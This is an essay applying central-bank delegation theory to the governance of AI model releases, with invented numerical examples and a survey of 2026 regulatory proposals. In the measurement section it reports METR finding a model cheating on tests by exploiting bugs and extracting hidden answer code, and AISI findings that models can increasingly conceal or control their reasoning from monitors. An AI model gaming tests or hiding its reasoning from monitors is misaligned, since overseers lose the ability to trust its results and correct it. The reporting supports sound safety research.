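Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model is worth 10 and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The model has a 0.9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or 0.2 percent if the developer first spends 1 on safety. For simplicity, assume the developer collects the whole 10 and pays nothing after a catastrophe.

Someone with the public's values would release a finished model with a 0.9 percent risk, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the expected harm of 9, leaving a net value of 1. The developer can foresee this and spends nothing on safety, since the model will go on sale anyway. Spending 1 on safety would have reduced the expected harm to 2 and raised the net value to 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

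This is time inconsistency. The best policy is to announce that no model with a risk above 0.5 percent will be approved, but once a model with a 0.9 percent risk exists, blocking it gives up a net value of 1. The cost of training makes the problem worse. If training costs 5, the model has a total value of −4, and the public would rather nobody had trained it. Once the developer has spent the 5, releasing the model still looks better than writing it off.

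Now suppose the decision belongs to a body that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 2,000. It blocks any model with more than a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and developers know this. The developer therefore spends the 1, the body approves the model, and the net value is 7.

| Who decides | Blocks models riskier than | Does the developer spend 1? | Net value | Net value if safety work fails a quarter of the time |
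|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the public's values | 1% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Safety-leaning body | 0.5% | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Much stricter body | 0.1% | No | 0 | 0 |

The body in the last row is like a central banker who cares only about inflation. It blocks even the 0.2 percent model, so the developer has no reason to make the model safer and the public loses the benefits. In this example, the safety bias helps if the body treats a catastrophe as a loss of between about 1,100 and 5,000. Above that range, the public would do better with someone who shares its values.

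The authority's lean toward safety causes a loss when safety work fails. Suppose that, with probability q, the developer spends the 1 on safety work but the risk stays at 0.9 percent. The authority then blocks a model that the public would have wanted to release, and the 1 is wasted. The expected net value is 7(1 − q) − q, or 7 − 8q, which is above 1 as long as q is below 0.75. The loss resembles the one from a conservative central banker's weak response to supply shocks, because both officials are too strict after bad luck.

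The developer must also find the effort worthwhile. A developer who collects the whole 10 will spend the 1 if q is below 0.9, but one who keeps only 2 of the 10 will spend it only if q is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the second developer makes no effort, and the body only blocks a model worth 1.

### When the lean is unnecessary

The authority's lean toward safety matters only for models that are tolerable but could be made much safer. If the model's risk without safety work were 2 percent, the expected harm would be 20, and an authority with the public's values would block the model. The developer would spend the 1 on safety work to avoid this, even if the authority had no lean. For the most dangerous models, a neutral authority with the power to block is enough.

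A neutral body might also earn a reputation for strictness. Suppose developers trust it to block models with a 0.9 percent risk as long as it blocked the last one. If it didn't, they spend nothing on their next model. Letting one through gains the body 1 now but loses it 6 on the next model, so it stays strict if it gives the next model at least a sixth of the weight of this one. The government in the inflation example needed a weight of at least a half, so reputation may be easier to sustain here, provided the body reviews models regularly and everyone can see how risky they were.

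The threat to block a model can work even if the government sometimes overrules the body. Suppose it overrules each block with probability r. A developer who spends nothing on safety expects to collect 10r. If safety work always succeeds, a developer who spends 1 on it is sure of 9. The developer therefore does the safety work unless an override is more than 90 percent likely. If all goes well, the body then never blocks anything, just as Lohmann's override can work without being used.

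### Liability as the alternative

Liability for harm could correct developers' incentives directly, much as Walsh's contract does for central bankers. If the developer had to pay the full 1,000 after a catastrophe, it would expect to gain 1 from releasing the unimproved model and 7 from improving it first. It would therefore pay for the improvement even if nobody could block the release.

Full liability would also handle failed safety work better. After a failure, the developer would still release the 0.9 percent model, as the public would want, so the expected net value would be 7 − 7q instead of 7 − 8q. The developer would make the effort whenever q is below about 0.86, the same threshold the public would choose.

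No developer can pay for a large enough catastrophe. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves* (Thomas, 2026) argues that AI companies will discount liability for catastrophes because they know they will be unable to pay. If courts can collect only what a developer has, its liability payments can't exceed its assets, however large the harm.

| Most the developer can pay | Expected payment without safety work | Expected payment with it | Does the developer spend 1? | Releases any model with a risk below |
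|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 2.0 | Yes | 1% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Yes | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No | 10% |

Safety work is worthwhile for the developer if it reduces its expected payments by more than 1. In this example, the developer must be able to pay about 143, or a seventh of the harm, for that to happen. A developer able to pay 200 would therefore do the work on this model. But it would also release a model with a 4 percent risk, at an expected net loss to the public of 30. A neutral authority could block that model, so partial liability combined with a neutral authority can sometimes replace a safety-leaning one.

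Insurance can make more money available after a disaster, but Thomas points out that private insurers of nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million. A single airliner is covered for between $750 million and $2 billion.

Another proposal is to make developers pay punitive damages for near misses. If near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes, damages of 100 for each near miss would give a developer the same incentive as full liability, and the developer could afford to pay them. Thomas objects that the law would have to define a near miss in a field that changes faster than legislatures and courts can. The damages would also have to rise and fall with the real risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet check.

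### Signs of the temptation in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a safety guarantee for new releases. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also writes that OpenAI, under the same pressure, cut the time it spent on safety testing before releases.

This reversal partly fits time inconsistency, because Anthropic made a promise early and later found it too hard to keep. But it gave competition as the reason. A developer that slows down while its rivals do not may lose customers and investors, and a rule binding them all equally would solve that problem even if neutral officials enforced it. The reversal is therefore better evidence for giving an authority binding power than for choosing unusually cautious people to run it.

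Governments have also wavered. After Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by the end of July. 杨's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the measures were too severe for the risk.

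This episode is hard to interpret. If OpenAI's changes made Sol safer, the threat of a block worked much as it does in the example. If the companies were right about the risk, the government corrected a mistake. The government gave in to temptation only if it let through models it still considered too dangerous.

The government's methods also made it harder for developers to prepare. In August, the policy advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases of leading models based on unspecified criteria. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, though a select group of companies would know the details. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether spending on safety will get its model approved.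 A strict authority with secret standards might therefore block more releases than a lenient one without making models much safer.

The evidence is clearer that the administration does not want to bind itself. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. Its text rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. On September 29, President Trump and several AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would strengthen internal controls and work with independent auditors. The accord is also voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as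 pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

But a government that prefers voluntary rules may care more about AI's benefits than the public does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Thomas cites a finding that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. These polls don't measure how people would weigh a 0.9 percent risk against a particular benefit, but they suggest that an authority could be much stricter than the present administration simply by sharing the public's values.

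### Who would decide under each proposal

Most of the American proposals from 2026 take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms have to join and pay for. It writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body of this kind in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says the body would decide which models are the most capable and write the tests for them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he does not say who would choose them. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them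 before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a similar organisation. It would have a board of independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency would hold a veto. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another version, which would answer to the SEC. This version would let technology and financial firms help set safety standards, according to 杨's summary, but what the regulator would test and the SEC's exact role remained unclear.

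OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would instead strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that already tests models. CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. Developers would make the final decision and have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model without penalty.

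This resembles the Bank of England's published advice before 1997. In the release example, advice changes the outcome only if a bad evaluation hurts the developer. If publishing a finding of 0.9 percent would cost the developer more than 1 in lost customers, it would do the safety work anyway. OpenAI argues that elected governments, rather than any one company, should decide how fast AI develops. Yet its blueprint would leave each release decision to the company that profits from it, while keeping developers liable for severe harm.

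Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that can block AI releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, would give a regulator power even earlier. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the UK's AI Security Institute into an independent regulator under a government department. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. The proposal would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and AI that improves other AI.

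A training licence deals with time inconsistency directly. A regulator that can refuse permission to train can require safety work as a condition, before the developer has spent the money. If the regulator can check the work, it gets the benefit of a safety-leaning authority without needing cautious members, and it can still allow the release of a model whose safety work fails through bad luck. But someone has to know in advance which safety work will be worth doing, which is the same difficulty Rogoff saw in detailed monetary rules.

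Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would leave less to officials' judgement. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in November.

| Proposal | Who sets the goal | Who picks the members | Can it block a release? | Who can overrule it |
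|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Largely the body itself, under federal oversight | Open | Not at first, later yes | Presumably the federal supervisor |
| Bessent's plan | Technology and financial firms would help, under the SEC | Open | Unclear | Presumably the SEC |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and the administration | The administration | No | Developers may reject its advice |
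| ControlAI's regulator | The law for outright bans, the board for thresholds | Open | Yes, and it can refuse training licences | Open |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress | Probably the president and Senate, as for other departments | The ban itself would | Congress, by changing the law |

None of these proposals is close to taking effect. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog working before the end of 2026, ideally within months (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That now looks very unlikely. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In October, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four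 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The Sanders and Casar bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### Neutral experts or cautious ones

None of these proposals requires members to be more cautious than the public. Hassabis wants independent technical experts. Google wants a board that balances safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". In his April article, Thomas described a similar board, with independent directors focused on safety and industry representatives who care about the speed of development. Some members of such a board might lean towards safety, but the others would offset them.

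Thomas's later and more detailed design would make a lean toward safety even less likely. Independent governors would outnumber industry's by two or three, but a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Industry governors could therefore reject any candidate known for unusual caution, the quality Rogoff would look for. The supervising agency could also veto candidates. Thomas instead aims to protect the board from capture by industry and, now that presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies, from political control.

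Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also concentrate on independence from industry. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would bar industry from funding the definition of what counts as safe, and reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. These measures should remove a bias towards release without introducing a bias towards safety.

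ControlAI comes closest to proposing a safety-leaning authority, because it would ban some kinds of AI whatever their benefits. But it puts that caution into the rules and asks only that the board take scientific advice. The Sanders and Casar bill does much the same through legislation. Both are closer to Friedman's fixed rule for the money supply than to Rogoff's conservative central banker, and they are rigid in the same way as Friedman's rule.

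The idea of copying central banks is not new. Marketplace's *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) asked whether a similar structure could govern AI, since central banks tend to see a crisis similarly and act on shared expertise. That reasoning supports relying on experts, but it applies equally well to experts who share the public's goals. None of the proposals described here uses Rogoff's argument that the bias itself could be useful.

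The authority could still come to lean towards safety even if no one asks it to. Thomas suggests that safety staff at AI companies could hold licences from the new body, which would give them a professional community like that of actuaries. If that community admires caution, people who want its respect may become stricter than the public, as central bankers may when they seek approval from people in finance. The opposite could happen if evaluators hope to work for the companies they test. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluation becomes a career in itself rather than a step towards a job at one of those companies.

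A government that did want a lean toward safety could also write it into the body's instructions, as Svensson proposed for inflation targets. In the release example, neutral officials ordered to block anything above 0.5 percent would behave exactly like the safety-leaning body, and voters could see how cautious the government had told the officials to be. Hassabis's standards body and ControlAI's board would set their own thresholds, so each could choose how far to lean. Walsh would deny a central bank this kind of goal independence.

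## Where AI risk differs from inflation

An order to block any model with more than a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is useful only if somebody can tell 0.5 percent from 0.9 percent, and nobody can reliably do that yet. Inflation is much easier to measure. Statistical offices publish it every month, and wage-setters, central bankers and voters all look at roughly the same figure.

### A risk without a gauge

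AI's closest equivalent to a published index is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

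The uncertainty can be wide, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) tested the model and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
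|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even without cheating, the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

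Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He is criticising other people's extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but a regulator would have to extrapolate too, since it must judge what a model will do after release.

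All of this concerns what models can do, but how likely they are to cause a catastrophe also depends on who uses them, what safeguards surround them and what the models do when nobody is checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies whether monitors can catch a model that misbehaves. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals.

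METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. By contrast, a fall in measured inflation is not usually a reason to fear that actual inflation has risen.

Part of the problem is access to evidence, which a law could fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A public authority could demand to see everything, but it would still lack a method, because there is, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, "no settled science of frontier assessment".

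AI risk has no published measure comparable to the inflation rate, which is a bigger problem for the alternatives to Rogoff's proposal than for the proposal itself. Walsh's contract bases a penalty on a published number, and Svensson's target has to be set in terms of one. Rogoff's proposal relies on appointing someone who dreads catastrophe, and that person will be strict without a penalty or a target.

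It does weaken the threat to block a model, though. In the release example, suppose the authority's test misreads a quarter of models, in either direction. If every developer did the safety work, the authority would know that a bad result was a false alarm and approve the model anyway, so developers would stop doing the work. The two sides can settle where one developer in five skips it and the authority blocks one bad result in five. The net value is then 5.45 instead of 7. With an authority that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000 instead of 2,000, only about one developer in fourteen skips the work, and the net value is 6.18. So a poor gauge is a reason for somewhat more bias, provided the authority still approves improved models. (They can also settle on something worse, where the authority distrusts every result, blocks everything, and nobody bothers with safety.)

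Risk measurements don't need to be very precise, because the authority in the example only has to separate a risk of 0.2 percent from one of 0.9 percent, a factor of 4.5. Most of this objection would no longer hold if two teams independently rated the same models, usually agreed to within that factor, and gave worse ratings to the models that later caused more incidents. Until then, Nguyen and colleagues advise certifying developers' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day.

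### Caring more or fearing more

Rogoff's banker expects the same results from a given policy as everyone else but weighs them differently. People who are especially worried about AI often also think disaster is more likely than the public does. A bias in beliefs can look exactly like a bias in values, but it can also have very different effects.

| Who decides | Expected harm it sees in the 0.9 percent model | Expected harm it sees in the 0.2 percent model | Result | Net value |
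|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts a catastrophe as 2,000 | 18 | 4 | Blocks the first, approves the second | 7 |
| Public's values, thinks every risk is twice as large | 18 | 4 | Blocks the first, approves the second | 7 |
| Public's values, thinks every risk is 1 point higher | 19 | 12 | Blocks both | 0 |

The first two bodies make the same decisions on every model. The third is convinced of a danger that no safety work can reduce, so developers gain nothing by doing the work, and the public gets none of the benefits. Rogoff's argument requires an official who is hard but possible to satisfy. Someone pessimistic about the risk may meet that condition, but not someone pessimistic about safety research.

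New inflation figures arrive every month, so a mistaken belief about inflation does not last long. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide that correction. If one person thinks each release carries a 0.9 percent risk of catastrophe and another thinks 1.8 percent, it would take about 250 releases without one to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower estimate. With estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 percent, it would take about 1,150. Long before then, both could reasonably say that the models had changed too much for the early releases to settle the disagreement.

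This also undermines the common practice of trusting experts because of their record. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is mainly about whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern people, but it begins with existing bodies such as central banks. Rost argues that delegation to them works because legislatures and voters can monitor the officials, assess their performance and take the power back. People who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still look at the expert's record. But an AI authority that has prevented a catastrophe may have the same record as one that has blocked harmless models for ten years.

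How a government picks members could make the problem worse. Suppose it wants someone with unusual values, and appoints whichever of ten equally skilled experts gives the highest estimate of a risk. That estimate will usually be too high, even if the ten are right on average, so the government would be selecting for overestimation without meaning to.

But the worried expert may be right. In that case the public would want the same decision if it knew what the expert knows, and the reason to delegate is expertise rather than bias. To help tell the two apart, members could publish their estimate of each model's risk separately from the level of risk they would accept. Outsiders could then score the members' forecasts of frequent events, such as security incidents or failures in testing. If a member forecast these well but accepted little risk, that would suggest their strictness comes mostly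 from values. Good forecasts of frequent events would be weaker evidence that a member's estimates of a catastrophe are sound, because a catastrophe may have quite different causes.

### Large surprises and permanent harm

In Rogoff's model, the larger the shocks, the closer the best banker's preferences are to the public's. AI produces large surprises, so a straightforward reading is that an AI authority should have only a small bias.

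That reading doesn't quite carry over to AI risk. A strict central banker responds too little to every shock, in either direction. The safety-leaning body in the release example disagrees with the public only about models whose risk lies between 0.5 and 1 percent. Both would block a model that turns out to be far more dangerous than expected and approve one that turns out to be very safe. If a model's risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, with every doubling equally likely, about 15 percent of models fall in the disputed range. If the risk could be as low as 0.01 percent, only about 10 percent do. Greater uncertainty about the danger can therefore make the bias matter less often.

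Rogoff's warning does hold, however, for surprises about benefits. Suppose that during a pandemic a new model is worth 100 because it would speed up the search for a vaccine, and that it carries a 6 percent risk. The public would release it, for a net gain of 40. The safety-leaning body counts the expected harm as 120 and blocks the model. This loses the public 40 times as much as blocking the ordinary model with a 0.9 percent risk.

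Harm from AI may also be irreversible, unlike the harm from ordinary monetary policy. A central bank that gets inflation wrong can correct it, though doing so causes a recession. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.7 percent, an average of 0.9 percent, and three more months of testing would reveal which. The delay would reduce the model's benefit from 10 to 8. Releasing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3.5, because half the time the risk turns out to be 0.1 percent and release brings a net benefit of 7, and the other half nobody releases the model.

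Even a neutral official would wait if the harm could be permanent. That risk is therefore a reason to give an official the power to delay, but not by itself a reason to appoint one with unusual values. It does change which mistake in choosing officials is worse. In the inflation example, a banker who was far too strict did more damage than one who was too mild. With AI, a government that appoints an overly strict board loses some benefits until it replaces the board, but an overly lenient board might allow permanent harm before the government can replace it.

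How permanent the harm is depends partly on how the model is released. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although it can't undo what people have already done with it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anybody can keep a copy. Delaying a release is useful only if testers learn something from the delay. Records of how much their estimates changed during extra months of testing would show whether the figures above are roughly right.

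### Regulators who may already lean towards safety

If officials are already more cautious than the public, choosing cautious people may make them too strict. Drug approval is the standard example. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suffers more for approving a bad drug than for rejecting a good one. Newspapers can name the people a bad drug killed, but not those who died for lack of a good one, the so-called "invisible graveyard".

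In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) try to measure whether the FDA is too strict. Drug trials are conventionally designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A stricter threshold lets through fewer ineffective drugs but rejects more effective ones. The paper estimates the harm from each kind of mistake, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes, and looks for the trial design with the lowest expected harm to patients. The first two rows below come from that paper and the others from an earlier version of the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

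| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Compared with this, the usual 2.5 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9 to 27.8% | Much too strict |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2 to 1.5% | Too lenient |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | Much too strict |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | Too strict |

For someone with advanced pancreatic cancer, trying a useless drug is a much smaller loss than missing one that works. The FDA has faster procedures for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that the faster procedures use a different approval threshold.

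The prostate result doesn't fit the blame explanation well, because an agency that feared visible deaths above everything should be too strict for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute part of the pattern to the usual thresholds, which came from quality control in manufacturing and ignore how severe a disease is. So the FDA's caution may come as much from an old convention as from fear. The figures also depend on the weight given to each kind of mistake, and patients and drug companies may disagree about that.

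Congress decided that another regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had become too cautious. The commission began work in 1975, after Congress split up an agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the commission to rewrite its mission so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and the commission adopted a new mission statement in January 2025. The commission must still protect the public, but its officials must now consider benefits that they had little reason to consider before. The law is evidence of what Congress believed, but the scarcity of American reactors does not prove that the regulator was too strict, because expensive construction and cheap natural gas also held them back.

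In the release example, suppose fear of blame makes any official treat a catastrophe as three times as bad as they otherwise would. An official with the public's values then acts as if the loss were 3,000 and blocks models with a risk above 0.33 percent. Developers do the safety work and the net value is 7, so there is no need to appoint a cautious official. An official chosen to count the loss as 2,000 would act as if it were 6,000 and block even the improved model, reducing the net value to zero.

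An AI authority might not be blamed in this lopsided way. Patients who would have benefited from an undeveloped drug do not know who they are, but an AI company with a finished model knows exactly how much it would lose if the model were blocked, and can publicize the loss. Its customers may already have seen an equivalent foreign model. Officials may also ignore the risk of a disaster so large that nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. These pressures favour approval, and the administration's reluctance in 2026 to bind itself suggests that they are strong.

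Montazerhodjat and Lo also point out that one can start from a regulator's threshold and work backwards to the relative harms that would justify it. If an AI authority published its estimate of each model's risk and benefit along with its decision, outsiders could infer how much weight it gave to a catastrophe. A government could appoint neutral members, observe which way they lean for a year or two, and only then decide whether they need correcting. That again requires risk estimates that people trust.

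### Developers beyond the authority's reach

A central bank can usually keep inflation low at home even when policy abroad is loose, because it controls its own currency. An AI authority can block a domestic model, but foreign developers remain free to continue, and a catastrophe caused by their models could cross borders.

Suppose that if the authority blocks the 0.9 percent model, a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous one that the domestic model would have kept out of the market. Blocking then gives the country only 4 of the 10 in benefits at the same risk, for a net value of −5, compared with 1 from releasing. The safety-leaning body counts the expected harm as 18, so it values releasing at −8 and blocking at −14, and it releases the model. It will block only if it thinks the chance of a foreign replacement is below about 57 percent.

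Domestic developers can work this out too. Once the chance is higher, they know the body will give way, so they stop paying for safety. A stricter body holds out longer. One that counted a catastrophe as 4,000 would keep blocking until the chance reached about 81 percent. Competition therefore strengthens the case for bias in one respect, but it also makes each block more damaging. An official who cared only about the safety of domestic models, and ignored what foreign ones might do, would be even more credible but could do great harm.

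But foreign developers are still behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day review like the one Hassabis proposes would use only part of that lead. However, the lead was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the time available for caution is shrinking. An authority could also make foreign companies pass the same tests before selling to domestic customers, but this would not stop people downloading open models or protect the country from harm that starts elsewhere.

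An agreement between countries would deal with the problem more directly, but a national authority may be a poor basis for one. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

Researchers could measure how much risk moves abroad by tracking where Anthropic's customers went when it had to disable Fable 5. If most went to other American companies, a block aimed at one developer shifts little risk overseas, though a rule binding all American developers might shift more. If many turned to Chinese models, the figures in the example are closer to the truth.

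### The criteria for delegation applied to AI

Alesina and Tabellini's list of which tasks suit officials and which suit politicians gives no single answer for AI.

| Feature of the task | How it applies to AI risk | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers' ability is very uncertain | Few people can test advanced models well, and it is hard to tell who they are | Official |
| The public's wishes may change | Most people have used AI for only a few years, and one disaster or one cure could change their minds | Politician |
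| Losers need compensation, or policies must fit together | AI affects jobs, energy, defence and trade all at once | Politician |
| Time inconsistency is a problem | Once a model exists, releasing it is tempting | Official |
| Costs come early and benefits late | Delay costs something now, while the disaster it prevents may be years away | Official |
| A small group has a lot at stake, and the courts are strong | A handful of companies have enormous sums at stake and can make campaign contributions | Official |
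| The policy divides benefits among voters | People disagree about who should gain from AI, and there is no accepted rule | Politician |

Four rows favour an official and three favour a politician, but counting them doesn't help because the theory doesn't assign them weights. The rows also rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI risk. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the official works hard because peers can recognise a good result. But if competent regulation reduces the chance of a catastrophe this year from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of a year without one rises only from 98 to 99 percent, so peers learn almost nothing about the regulator from a year without a catastrophe. The row on small groups has the weakness discussed earlier, since AI companies can offer officials well-paid jobs. Many officials would also come from these companies, because so few people are able to do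 the testing.

Maskin and Tirole's arguments also conflict when applied to AI. They favour unaccountable officials for technical questions where voters learn the results too late, and model testing fits that description well. But they would leave the most important decisions to elected politicians, and few decisions are more important than whether to accept a small risk of a global disaster. That advice relies on a later election, which does little good if the first mistake causes the disaster.

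One answer is that "AI risk" covers several tasks. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon looks like a job for an official on nearly every row, while deciding how much unemployment to accept for faster growth looks like a job for a politician. The hard case is deciding what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, which requires technical knowledge but is also a value judgement on which the public may change its mind. Polling people on the same specific trade-off every year would help show whether it does. If the answers stay stable, as Alesina and Tabellini believe they do for inflation, a government could write them into an official's mission, but if they change with the news, a fixed mission will soon differ from what the public wants.

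### What happened when a board used its power

OpenAI's nonprofit board was probably the closest thing to a safety-leaning authority that the AI industry had produced. OpenAI started as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, and the nonprofit's directors kept control when it created a for-profit company in 2019. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

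OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it made little difference. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him. Many of them were due to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Caputo considers their replacements less worried about catastrophe, and writes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

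The OpenAI case is better evidence about who can overrule an authority than about how a safety decision would fare, because the directors were not blocking a dangerous model and they explained themselves badly. Nobody had a formal power to override the board like the British Treasury's power over the Bank of England, but employees and an investor could make the board's decision too damaging to keep. This fits Posen's view that an independent central bank needs powerful defenders, such as the financial sector. At OpenAI, the most powerful groups wanted the board's decision reversed.

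Caputo proposes copying the protections of independent agencies inside AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appointed the group that reviewed its models' dangers, and its members served for a year with no protection from dismissal. Caputo would have the board approve appointments, protect members from removal and set aside money for their work regardless of the company's growth. These measures would have protected the safety staff from Altman, but not the board from everyone else.

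Anthropic has tried a sturdier arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the terms on which the company went public in November. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and this power has no end date. Ordinary shareholders cannot vote those directors out, which removes one of the pressures on a cautious board.

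But the Trust does not decide which models to release. It chooses most of the directors who oversee the people who do, so it is more like a government that appoints a central bank's governors than like the governors themselves. On almost everything except the choice of directors, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. That control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's terms can also be amended, so its independence depends on who can amend them and how quickly. And voting rules cannot stop employees from leaving, or investors from selling, if the Trust's directors hold back a model that a competitor is about to match.

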